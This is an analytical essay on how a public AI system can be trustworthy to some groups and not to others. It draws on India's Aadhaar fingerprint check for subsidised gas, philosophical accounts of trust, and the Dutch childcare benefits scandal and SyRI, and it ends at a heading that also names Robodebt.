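# Designing public AI for a divided population: when a system is trustworthy to some groups and not to others

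## How one public system can be trustworthy to some groups and not to others

A public-serving AI system is one that a public body runs, or pays others to run, for a whole population. Examples include software that screens welfare claims, face and fingerprint matching in a national identity service, and a chatbot that answers questions for a public health service. Such a system has one design but many users, who differ in income, health, politics and much else, so it can serve some groups well and others badly. Each group can have good reason for its opinion of the system. Philosophers, political scientists and computer scientists study this as a problem of trustworthiness.

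In September 2026, for example, India's petroleum ministry announced that from 1 October households would have to pass a biometric check against Aadhaar, the national identity system, to buy cooking gas cylinders at the subsidised price. The ministry wanted to remove duplicate and ineligible connections and to stop people diverting household cylinders to businesses, as IANS reported in *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). A delivery worker can do the check at the door with a mobile app, and anyone who declines it can still buy gas at the market price.

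Suppose a retired clerk and her neighbour, a bricklayer, both have to scan a fingerprint to get cheap gas. The software recognises the clerk, so she keeps getting it. Years of handling bricks have worn the bricklayer's fingertips smooth, so the reader repeatedly rejects him, and he pays the market price until somebody fixes the problem. The software and the rule are the same for both of them. If the clerk calls the system trustworthy and the bricklayer calls it untrustworthy, both may be right.

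### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

The clerk and the bricklayer are both *trustors*, people who rely on a system and can be harmed if it fails them. The *trustee* is the person, institution or machine they rely on. *Trust* is an attitude, the trustor's willingness to depend on the trustee despite the risk. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) starts from a similar definition, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, but warns that scholars disagree about whether trust is an attitude, a behaviour or a relationship.

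The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and *trustworthiness* as a property. The trustee has or lacks that property whether or not anyone trusts it, so people may trust a system that will fail them or refuse to trust one that would have served them well. If a ministry successfully advertises a faulty identity check, it increases people's trust in the check without making it more trustworthy.

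Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment by the trustee. If a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed but would be odd to feel betrayed, because the shelf made no commitment. The objection is weaker for public systems. The ministry behind the fingerprint reader has told households what they will get and on what terms, so the bricklayer can reasonably feel that the ministry has let him down. Lahusen and his co-authors accordingly study the software together with the practices of the office that uses it and the regulations that govern both.

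A decision has *legitimacy* when people have reason to accept it even if it goes against them, as the losers of a fair election do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word, about what people believe about an authority, from a normative sense, about whether its power is justified. Surveys can measure only the beliefs, or "perceived legitimacy". The philosopher John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so an institution can be unjust in some respects and still be legitimate. But groups may disagree about legitimacy too. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has pointed out that political institutions often lack it from the standpoint of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust.

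### Trustworthy simply, to someone, or in some matter

Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence "The identity system is trustworthy" expresses a complete thought. They distinguish three forms of the claim by the number of blanks to fill in.

- One-place: *Y* is trustworthy. The claim names only the trustee.
- Two-place: *Y* is trustworthy to *X*. The claim names a trustor as well.
- Three-place: *Y* is trustworthy to *X* in respect of *Φ*, where *Φ* stands for some matter or task.

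In everyday life, too, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. For the clerk, the identity system may be trustworthy in confirming who she is but not in keeping her address from a determined official.

Most theories of trustworthiness are two-place or three-place. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, by the philosopher Karen Jones, defines trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that the other person is counting on you. Both vary with who is counting on you and for what. Some philosophers defend the one-place form, however. *What is trustworthiness?* (Kelp and Simion, 2023) explains both "Ann is trustworthy" and "Ann is trustworthy when it comes to keeping your secrets" by Ann's disposition to fulfil her obligations.

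Policy documents tend to call a system trustworthy without discussing to whom. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI treated a system as trustworthy when its risks were acceptable. For high-risk systems, this would be decided by a conformity assessment before launch, which in many cases the developer could carry out. Such a certificate applies to the product and does not record to whom it is trustworthy. Researchers have begun to move away from this approach. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, describes a shift from treating trustworthiness as a property of a single system towards an interest in institutions whose harms fall unevenly across populations.

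### The driverless car and the relativity problem

A claim that a system is trustworthy should say to whom. *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2022), a paper about national identity systems, illustrates why with a thought experiment. It starts with a natural definition, that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to do what people trust you to do. Now imagine that a terrorist gets into a driverless car, trusting it to run over a group of pedestrians. If the car does so, it is trustworthy by this definition, but the pedestrians would disagree. If the car instead accepts the instruction and then takes the terrorist to the nearest police station, the pedestrians could call it trustworthy but the terrorist could not. The car can't be trustworthy to both in either case, so simply calling it trustworthy leaves out what we most need to know, which is who can trust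 it.

Whether a system is trustworthy may depend on which group is judging it. Nobody minds if a car is untrustworthy to terrorists, but the paper's concern is that society divides along many other lines, such as rich and poor, liberal and conservative, or vaccinated and unvaccinated. A benefits screener, for example, might be trustworthy to the rich but not to the poor, and no government could be comfortable with that.

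The car example differs from ordinary politics in two ways. First, the terrorist's trust has no moral claim on anybody. On Kelp and Simion's account, the car would be no less trustworthy for failing the terrorist, since no one can be obligated to commit a massacre. The political cases are harder in this respect because a public body has obligations to both rich and poor citizens. Second, the terrorist and the pedestrians want opposite things from the car, whereas rich and poor citizens want many of the same things from an identity system, such as accurate records and protection against thieves. This makes the political cases easier, because the two groups' interests conflict only in some matters, which is a good reason to keep the third blank in mind.

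This leads Smart and colleagues to what they call the *relativity problem*: the more people and matters a system has to serve, the harder it is for the system to be trustworthy to all of them. If being trustworthy to everyone means being trustworthy to each group in each matter, then a system serving 10 groups in 20 matters has 200 combinations to get right. An eleventh group adds 20 more and removes none, so widening the system's reach can never make the task easier, even if all the groups want the same thing. Conflict between groups is a worse difficulty, because getting one combination right may then rule out another. If one group can have what it wants in a matter only when another group does not, better engineering will not satisfy both.

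The paper suggests that the problem may be soluble. Its own proposal, the expectation-oriented account, defines being trustworthy as minimising the errors in what people expect when they place their trust. Under this definition, one system could be trustworthy to everybody.

### Three sources of a split

A system can be trustworthy to one group and not to another for at least three reasons, and the remedy for one may be useless or harmful when applied to the others.

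The bricklayer faces a *performance gap*, meaning the system makes more mistakes, or worse ones, for his group than for the clerk's. Everyone involved, including the ministry, wants his scan to succeed, but such gaps can go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, writes that a report from the British government office overseeing digital identity found shortcomings in how providers test their products across demographic groups and in the alternatives they offer to biometric checks.

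A woman who runs a tea stall and boils her water on a subsidised household cylinder may have perfectly legible fingerprints and still be harmed by the check, because its purpose is to keep subsidised gas out of businesses like hers. The better it works, the worse off she is. This is a *conflict of purpose*, where the system does what its builders intended and that works against a group's interests. Even if the ministry is right that she should pay the full price, she would still be unwise to count on the system to protect her livelihood.

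A *conflict of values* arises when groups disagree about what a right or fair output would be. Suppose a parent asks a public health chatbot whether to vaccinate a healthy child against an illness that is usually mild in children. Some people think a good answer should give weight to protecting frail neighbours, while others think it should consider only the risks to the child. The two sides could agree on every medical fact and still want different answers. Laux and his co-authors note that disputes about what counts as a "right" or "fair" decision are likely wherever the use of AI becomes highly politicised.

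More accurate fingerprint readers would help the bricklayer, but they would not help the stallholder and might make her position worse. Nor will better accuracy settle what the chatbot ought to tell the parent. Overall figures rarely show which kind of split is present. Nearly 90% of household gas customers had already completed the check, according to the Free Press Journal's *LPG Subsidy Rule Changes From October 1*. The rest could include people the reader rejects, people with something to hide, people who object on principle and people who have not got round to it.

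### How the divisions differ

The divisions between rich and poor, liberal and conservative, and vaccinated and unvaccinated people are very different in kind. The table gives a rough comparison, which varies by country.

| Division | Do people choose their side? | Can they change sides? | Does the state record it? | Does one side depend more on public services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor | Mostly not | Yes, though often slowly and not at will | Largely, through tax and benefit files; informal earnings escape | Yes, the poor do, often heavily |
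| Liberal and conservative | In part; upbringing matters too | Yes, at any time | Usually not, and many people would object if it did | Not as such |
| Vaccinated and unvaccinated | Often, but some people have medical reasons or poor access | In one direction, although protection can lapse | Often, in health records of varying quality | Not as such, though illness can create a need for care |

These differences affect what a designer can find out and what they may reasonably ask of people. A benefits office that holds income data can check whether its screener makes more mistakes about poorer claimants. It could not easily run the same check for conservatives, and trying would alarm many of them. Choice matters because a public body may sometimes tell people they can avoid a burden by acting differently. That reply has some force when people decline a vaccine they could safely take, but very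 little when they are poor. Dependence affects how much harm a failure does. A wrongly stopped payment may only irritate a household with savings, while a household without savings may miss meals.

### Why people cannot simply leave

A private firm may be trustworthy to its own customers and leave everyone else to its competitors. A customer who dislikes one bank's app can switch to another bank, and a bank can decline to serve certain customers. Public services seldom allow this. Laux and colleagues observe that citizens often have no choice but to use a public service and pay for it, through taxes or insurance premiums, whether or not they want AI involved. Lahusen and colleagues add that public authorities are sole providers in sensitive areas of life, have privileged access to personal data and make binding decisions.

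One large example is Social Security, the US federal pension and disability programme. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Social Security has reached 105 million online accounts, and that identity checks through two sign-in services, Login.gov and ID.me, have become central to using them. If those checks repeatedly reject a pensioner, she cannot move her contributions to another programme.

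India's gas rule lets people decline the biometric check and pay the market price for a cylinder. This may not make the check voluntary, as the title of Burt's *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (2026) suggests. The market price takes a larger share of a small income, so a poor family with qualms about biometrics will probably submit to the scan, while a well-off family with the same qualms can afford to refuse.

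High take-up of a public system is weak evidence that people trust it, because people sometimes have to count on something they gravely doubt. Jones calls these cases "inescapable dependencies". Some of the 90% who completed the gas check may have been in that position.

Because people cannot opt out of a public system, it also needs legitimacy in a way that most consumer products do not. Public authority is backed by coercive power, which requires a justification that the people subject to it could accept. Following correct procedure may not be enough. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, argues that legitimacy also depends on whether citizens can understand a decision, contest it and obtain redress.

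Replacing the technology may only move the problem to a different group. On 30 October 2026, India's minister for village councils told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) discusses a plan to use voter identity cards instead. A bricklayer whose worn fingertips fail Aadhaar's fingerprint check might welcome a card. But an official revision of the electoral rolls had already removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people, and the article warns that these people could also lose their benefits.

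## What being trustworthy to everyone could require

A ministry that wants its benefits screener to be trustworthy to every group must define "trustworthy" before anyone can test for it. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, which would lead designers to build different systems. The ministry could satisfy one definition by giving its contractor the right financial incentives, another by keeping its promises, and another by persuading some people not to apply.

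### Interests and commitments

The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust through self-interest. In a 2002 book quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he argued that I trust you when I believe you have your own reasons to look after me. You want our relationship to continue, so my interests become part of yours. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*. For example, a greengrocer who wants you to come back next week has a reason not to sell you rotten pears.

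On this view, a designer should make the operator's interests depend on those of each group. The ministry might, for example, pay the contractor less for every wrong refusal, whoever the applicant was. Without this, the groups that depend most on the service have the least influence over it. Poor claimants cannot switch to another provider, and an official who will never meet them has no relationship with them to preserve.

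Hardin concluded that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies, because they rarely know enough about what lies in an official's interest. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, quotes this conclusion and disputes it, arguing that trust can be more than a prediction about interests. If you arrange to meet a friend in a café, you may predict that she will come, but you also think she ought to, since she knows you are waiting. Citizens can hold officials to the same kind of expectation without working out what the officials stand to gain. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge*, concedes that trust in government may be overrated but thinks that calling it impossible is an overstatement.

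If trust can rest on what people ought to do, perhaps trustworthy people are those who do what they ought to. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) builds on the view that trust involves a commitment by the person trusted, and defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments.

On this account, trustworthy people are cautious about taking on new commitments and diligent about the ones they have, whatever their motives. According to the book's chapter *Trustworthiness*, a person can be trustworthy while avoiding commitments as far as possible. However, friendship and work bring *meta-commitments*, commitments to take on further commitments later.

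This account suits a divided public better than Hardin's, because people with opposed interests can still agree on whether a ministry has kept its commitments. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies the idea to officials. Citizens mainly judge which commitments an official has and whether the official fulfils them, and only secondarily whether the official wants to serve their interests.

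But a trustee can also meet this standard by doing less. A driverless car that rejected every journey request would break no commitments, yet nobody would call it trustworthy. Hawley recognises this problem and warns that people who avoid new commitments place significant burdens on those around them as well as on themselves.

### Obligations, and functions that work against people

Kelp and Simion, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, have an answer to the idle car. People can have obligations they never agreed to. On this account, machines can too, because they have functions. A machine's function comes partly from its designers' intentions and partly from the history of its kind. For example, people go on making knives because earlier knives cut, so a knife ought to cut even if its maker deliberately made it blunt.

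When a system's history conflicts with its designers' intentions, its trustworthiness depends on the history. Suppose designers built a cancer-detection program to miss common tumours. It would be untrustworthy even though it worked as they intended, because people use such programs to find tumours.

The account also explains why the usual lists of desirable properties, such as safety and explainability, fit some systems better than others. A credit-scoring system ought to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know what to change. A tumour detector may not need to be explainable to patients, who could understand little of a technical explanation.

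However, an obligation to fulfil a function is only as good as the function. A video site's recommender exists to keep people watching, and it may do this reliably by showing conspiracy videos to viewers who linger over them. Lenders use credit scoring to reduce defaults overall, and a model can achieve that while making poor predictions about a small minority. Under some conditions, making the model more accurate for the minority necessarily makes it less accurate overall. Both systems fulfil their functions, so both would seem trustworthy on this account, even though many people who call for trustworthy AI are worried about exactly these kinds of systems.

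A public body could easily build something similar. Suppose the ministry commissions its screener to cut spending, and the software ends up stopping payments mostly to people who seldom appeal. It would save money, but the claimants would be foolish to trust it. Restricting the account to systems whose function is to get facts right doesn't help, because that would exclude a harmless program that writes code as well as the recommender.

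A more promising repair starts from the role the system takes over. A caseworker who refuses a claim owes the claimant certain things, such as an explanation, and the ministry still owes them when software makes the decision. The software need not supply all of them itself. Claimants lose nothing if the staff still understand each case well enough to explain it, but if the staff have relied on the software for so long that they no longer do, the system has to provide the explanation.

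This brings the claimants' interests back into the definition, but someone has to decide which norms *should* govern a caseworker's role. Existing practice is a poor guide where it was unjust, and rich and poor citizens may well disagree about where that was.

### The expectation-oriented account

Smart and colleagues try to avoid that argument by asking how often a system fails to meet the expectations people have when they trust it, instead of whose interests it serves.

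A good promisor keeps promises and avoids making ones that are impossible to keep. Someone who promises to repay a loan with no means of doing so has promised badly, even if a lottery win later covers the debt.

Next, they consider a military drone that fights for a blue force against a red force. It seems clear that the drone can't be trustworthy to both, but it has promised the red soldiers nothing, and none of them expects its help. The paper supposes that if one tried to rely on it, the drone would make clear that it could not help. Similarly, a human soldier who refuses to defect has not misled the enemy, even though they can't rely on that soldier.

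In the third case, Jane does whatever Sarah trusts her to do but has no intention of doing anything for Bill. If she lets Bill go on trusting her, she will let him down. But if she tells him plainly that she won't do what he wants, he has no right to feel betrayed later, and she isn't at fault if he keeps counting on her. So Jane can turn down Bill's trust and still be trustworthy, even to Bill. The same reasoning applies to tasks. A woman who can't fly a plane is no less trustworthy for that, because she would say no if her husband asked her to fly one.

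A trustee can therefore reduce errors in people's expectations either by doing what they expect or by correcting the expectation before they act on it. For the bricklayer whose fingertips are too worn for the fingerprint reader, the ministry could buy a better reader or tell him in advance that the scan may fail.

To be trustworthy without qualification, and not just to some people, a trustee must give every such error equal weight. A ministry that corrected the clerk's misunderstandings but ignored the bricklayer's would not meet this standard. A trustee that weighs errors equally can still treat people differently. Smart and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system may fulfil some trustors' expectations and change those of others. Weighing errors equally also means disregarding the stakes, so a wrong refusal that deprives a household of a weekend away counts the same as one that leaves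 a household without meals.

The account would resolve the relativity problem this way, but partly by requiring less of a trustworthy system. The drone has not betrayed the red soldiers, but it may still kill them. The stallholder who boils her tea on subsidised gas is in a similar but less serious position. If the ministry tells her clearly that the biometric check exists to keep household cylinders out of businesses, it has not misled her, and by this standard the system may be trustworthy even to her, although she still has to pay the market price.

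### Advice for designers

Most of the account's practical advice is useful even to a designer who rejects the definition. Smart and colleagues recommend stating honestly what a system can and can't do, and what people must do to make it work. The aim is to give people accurate expectations rather than persuade them that the system is trustworthy. They compare this to *xin*, a Confucian idea that the philosopher Winnie Sung has interpreted as the effort to make others see you as you really are.

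They also want published commitments to bind a system on matters such as privacy. Engineers can write some of these commitments so that software can check them. For example, if an identity service has promised to keep addresses private and an official asks for one, the software would compare the request with the promise and refuse it.

A system's commitments to different groups must not contradict one another. If a blue soldier is ordered to win the red soldiers' trust and then betray it, one side will have misplaced its trust whatever the soldier does. An identity service has the same problem if citizens are promised privacy and a particular official is promised total obedience, so designers should not give any single party unlimited command over it.

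A commitment may have conditions. The paper's example is a privacy promise that covers only law-abiding citizens and so does not apply to a known terrorist. This is reasonable in itself, but conditions need checking, because even an honest promise to "all applicants with a permanent address" excludes everyone who is homeless.

People can also misplace their trust while using a system, and a well-designed system would step in. It would have to detect that a person is about to rely on it, assess whether it can do what they expect, and tell them if it can't. If a user describes chest pain, for example, a health chatbot might explain that it cannot rule out a heart attack and give the emergency number. The 2022 paper acknowledged that many identity systems weren't intelligent enough to do this, which is one reason it put so much emphasis on informing people beforehand. A fingerprint reader can't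 do this alone, but the delivery worker holding it might be able to step in.

Finally, people can sometimes adjust a system to fit their own expectations. For example, an identity service could let each person decide which organisations may see which details. This could help privacy-minded conservatives and liberals without requiring the ministry to know their politics, although people with little time or confidence may keep the default settings.

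### When a warning replaces a repair

An invented example shows what can go wrong if a public body uses the expectation-oriented account as its only standard. Suppose 100 better-off people and 100 poor people apply for a benefit, and all 200 are entitled to it and expect a correct decision. The screener decides correctly for 95 of the better-off applicants and 70 of the poor ones, and wrongly refuses the other 35.

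The ministry is considering two plans. Plan A improves the software so that it decides correctly for 90 of the poor applicants. Plan B leaves the software unchanged and publishes a warning that it handles irregular earnings badly. Of the 30 poor applicants whom the software would have failed, 25 see that the warning applies to them and stay away.

| | Today | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off people who apply | 100 | 100 | 100 |
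| Better-off people who get a correct decision | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Poor people who apply | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Poor people who get a correct decision | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Errors in applicants' expectations | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| People served | 165 | 185 | 165 |
| Entitled people who go without | 35 | 15 | 35 |

A ministry that wanted only to minimise errors in expectations would choose Plan B, which has 10 errors to Plan A's 15. But Plan A serves 20 more people, all of them poor. Plan B also looks more accurate, with the screener deciding correctly for 93% of the poor people who still apply (70 out of 75), compared with 90% under Plan A, because the figure leaves out the people it would have failed who no longer apply.

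The example also favors Plan B by assuming that the warning deters no one whom the screener would have served. If it deterred 20 of them, the number served would fall to 145, but the number of errors would stay at 10. People who never apply place no trust in the system, so it can't disappoint them, and by the same reasoning the ministry could eliminate every error by closing the service.

Plan B is still better than doing nothing. It spares 25 people a pointless application, and some of them may find help elsewhere sooner. A ministry could also carry out Plan A and then warn the people whom the improved software still fails. But a leaflet costs much less than better software, so a ministry that gets equal credit for either will be tempted to issue only the leaflet.

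The account may be wrong, but it may also describe trustworthiness correctly, if trustworthiness is only part of what a public body owes people. A plumber who admits that he can't mend your boiler is trustworthy, but you still need it mended. Jane could turn Bill away because she owed him nothing, whereas the ministry owes every entitled applicant a correct decision. Hawley writes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* that individuals have no general obligation to be reliable in whatever matters to other people, but that we can require our public institutions to be reliable in the respects that matter to us.

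Smart and colleagues do not discuss a case like this, but their paper suggests a good reply. They write that identity systems ought to be trustworthy to everyone they are likely to affect, and they want such systems to be bound by public commitments. Suppose the ministry has promised a correct decision to everyone entitled to the benefit. Issuing a warning doesn't release it from that promise, just as Jane couldn't settle a debt to Bill by telling him not to expect the money. If each of the 25 people who stay away counts as a broken promise, Plan B has 35 failures and Plan A has 15, so Plan A is better.

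The reply succeeds only if the ministry has made a broad promise, which the account does not require. The ministry could promise correct decisions only to "applicants with regular earnings" and keep that promise. Its duty to serve other applicants must have another source, such as the law that created the benefit or the principle that a state owes something to all its citizens. The example therefore shows that the account is not a sufficient standard for a public service, though it does not refute the account as a definition of trustworthiness.

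### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat the screener itself as a candidate for trust, as this report has so far. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. On his account, trusting someone involves having confidence in them, believing they are competent and being vulnerable to what they do, and AI can meet all of these conditions. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the other party acts out of goodwill or a sense of what they owe you. AI can't meet these further conditions because it has no feelings towards anyone and nobody can hold it morally responsible.

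Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him as long as the sanctions last, but they do not trust him. Ryan thinks that theories which reduce trust to a prediction, as Hardin's arguably does, can't account for the difference between relying on someone and trusting them.

Ryan was criticising a group of experts convened by the European Commission, who proposed in 2019 that AI itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. He worries that this lets those people and organisations avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car made its own decision. Ryan proposes separating reliance from trust. Users of eBay, for instance, rely on its software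 and trust the company.

Defenders of "trustworthy AI" can point out that people already call data and products trustworthy without crediting them with feelings, so the dispute may be partly about words. There is also some doubt about whether organisations can be trustworthy. Hawley tentatively suggests that, for groups, we could manage with the idea of reliability alone. On this view, an official statement can be like a reading from a complicated machine, where we hold the designers, operators and maintainers responsible without supposing that the machine has told us anything. We need not know who these people are. The bricklayer can resent whoever bought a fingerprint reader without trying it on manual workers. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers that we can trust groups, and not merely rely on them, because groups make commitments.

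For someone commissioning a public system, this disagreement matters little for testing, since the screener's error rates are the same whether or not we call it trustworthy, but it matters more for accountability. A ministry that accepted Ryan's view would state what its software does reliably and for whom, and name the office accountable when it fails, rather than certify the software as trustworthy. It would also be wary of advertising a health chatbot as a caring friend, because that invites users to count on goodwill the software does not have. One can still call a system trustworthy for convenience, as long as "the system" includes the people who run it.

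### A working standard

A designer can take something from each of these accounts without settling which is correct. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, a record of a discussion introduced by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, offers a simple starting point in its claim that judging trustworthiness requires judging honesty, competence and reliability. For a public system, reliability can count as part of competence. Designers also need to test for purpose, because a system can be honest and competent but still hostile, and for recourse, because even a good system will fail some people, who then need a human with the power to put things right.

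The table applies the four tests to the bricklayer and the stallholder.

| Test | What to ask about each group | The bricklayer | The stallholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Do the people entitled to the service get a correct result, counting those who stay away? | No, the reader keeps rejecting him | Yes, the reader recognises her |
| Purpose | Is the system meant to serve this group's interests? If not, can the public body justify that to them? | Yes, the ministry wants him to have cheap gas | No, the check is meant to stop her using household gas at work, perhaps justifiably |
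| Honesty | Do people know what the system will and won't do for them before they depend on it? | Only if someone has told him that worn fingertips may fail | Only if someone has explained the rule on business use |
| Recourse | Can a person with a grievance reach someone who is able to act on it in time? | He needs another way to prove who he is, and his money back | She needs a chance to contest the rule, as there is no mistake to correct |

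Asking these questions about each group separately prevents a good result for the clerk from offsetting a bad one for the bricklayer. The competence test also reveals the problem with Plan B, because it counts the 25 people who stayed away. Plan B would rightly do well on honesty, but the competence test would still show that 30 of the 100 poor people entitled to the benefit go without it.

A procedure that looks the same for everyone may also give some people less recourse. Hawley observes that poverty, poor health and social exclusion make it harder for people to keep their commitments, often in ways that others can't see. If an appeal lapses when the claimant misses one appointment, a claimant with an unreliable bus service and a sick child has less recourse in practice than the written rules provide.

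A system can fail a test and still be acceptable. Every tax authority, for example, rightly works against the interests of tax evaders. How well a system must do on one test may also depend on how well it does on another. A screener that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten might be tolerable if a caseworker can reverse the decision the same afternoon, but if an appeal takes six months, the same error rate could leave a family with no savings unable to pay its rent.

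## Finding the divisions that matter before building

A designer who wants to test a system separately for each group must first decide which groups to test. Any population divides in more ways than anyone can test, and most of those divisions don't affect how well a given system works. A fingerprint reader works equally well for liberals and conservatives, but it works less well for bricklayers than for clerks because manual work wears down fingerprints. Identifying the groups that matter is harder before a scandal than after one, but it is more useful because the design can still change.

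### A procedure for listing the groups

The characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, race and disability, are an obvious starting point. But a designer who checked only these would have missed the bricklayer, whose difficulty comes from his job, and the stallholder, whose difficulty comes from where she uses her gas. A designer can find groups like these by tracing the system from the information it takes in to the consequences of its outputs.

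1. Write down every piece of information the system will use, every decision it will influence and everyone who will receive its output, including other departments.
2. For each piece of information, ask whose records are likely to be missing, wrong or unusual. This finds performance gaps.
3. For each decision, ask who would be worse off if the system worked perfectly. This finds conflicts of purpose.
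4. For each decision, ask who would deny that the "correct" answer is correct. This finds conflicts of values.
5. Show the draft list to front-line staff, advice charities and members of the groups, and compare it with old complaints.
6. Look for people who belong to several groups at once, and give them a row of their own if the system could affect them differently.

Each row should list what the group could gain and lose, whether it can avoid the system, how the institution has treated it before, and which of the three sources of a split applies. The bricklayer's row would show that he gains cheap gas, loses it if the scan fails, can avoid the scan only by paying more, and faces a performance gap.

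Designers can easily leave out the question about earlier treatment because the new system has not done anything yet. But a group that the office has wronged before has good reason to want more evidence, and the office's old records may lead the new software to repeat that treatment. If a row shows a serious loss, no way out and a bad history, the designer should change the plan or drop it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

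Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that low-income families could get back up to 96% of their costs and high-income families about 33%. The tax office paid the money in advance and calculated the exact entitlement later, so parents who had received too much had to repay the difference.

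Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a *risk classification model* on applications for childcare and housing benefit. Its developers built it by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and passed the highest-scoring ones to an official, who did not learn the reasons for the scores.

One factor in the model's score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which showed roughly how long they had lived in the country, the finance ministry told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). From March 2016 at the latest, the model also used low income, and a higher income lowered the score, according to the magazine LINDA.

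An official analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compared the childcare applicants whom the model selected between 2015 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefit.

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

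The Dutch national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, examined people's origins as well as their nationality in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* It found that the model selected people of foreign origin 8.39 times as often as people of Dutch origin in 2014, and 5.74 times as often in 2018.

The model selected cases for review, and officials decided whether to change the benefit. The government's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* says that existing benefits continued until an official had finished the review and that only new applicants had to wait, although Amnesty writes that selection immediately suspended payments. After review, officials stopped the benefit in 39% of the 26,054 childcare cases, cut it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and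 raised it in 7%.

In these reviews, a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's share of the costs was enough for the office to end the benefit and reclaim everything it had paid. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. If the office had labelled parents fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. In a speech presenting a parliamentary inquiry's findings, its chair, van Nispen (2024), quoted a mother whom the office had told to repay €125,000.

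Tens of thousands of parents had similar experiences. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. The data protection regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the regulator later fined the office another €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled.

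Not all of this can be blamed on the algorithm. A later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), noted that only about 5,500 of the 80,000 people the model selected were among the recognised victims, so most victims must have come to the office's attention in other ways. Among those selected over childcare benefit, the share who were recognised victims was higher, at about 22%. The study also found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them than after other checks.

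That finding offers limited reassurance because the comparison group for childcare was people selected for receiving large benefits, and the human rights institute found that this check also fell much more often on people of foreign origin. The rules caused most of the harm, and the model helped determine which people were subject to them. In both groups, officials rarely sent a reminder before acting. In a sample of 600 childcare cases selected by the model, 221 parents did not reply fully to a request for documents, and officials reminded only 71 of them.

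*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry report, reached a similar view of the rules, finding that the law had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office.

The tax office did not assess the model's risks to human rights before using it. If it had filled in a row for single parents on low incomes, the row would have shown a large gain, a possible loss of tens of thousands of euros and no easy way to opt out, since these parents needed childcare to work. All three kinds of split were present. The model picked these parents out far more often, the office needed to recover money from them to cover the cost of its checks, and the parents would have denied that a missing signature was fraud. Some of this could have been known at the time, because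 four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.

### SyRI and Robodebt

Another Dutch system, SyRI ("system risk indication"), divided people by where they lived. It combined records from many government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, and public bodies used it only in deprived neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so residents could not check it or defend themselves against it. The court also saw a danger that it would discriminate against poor people and immigrants.

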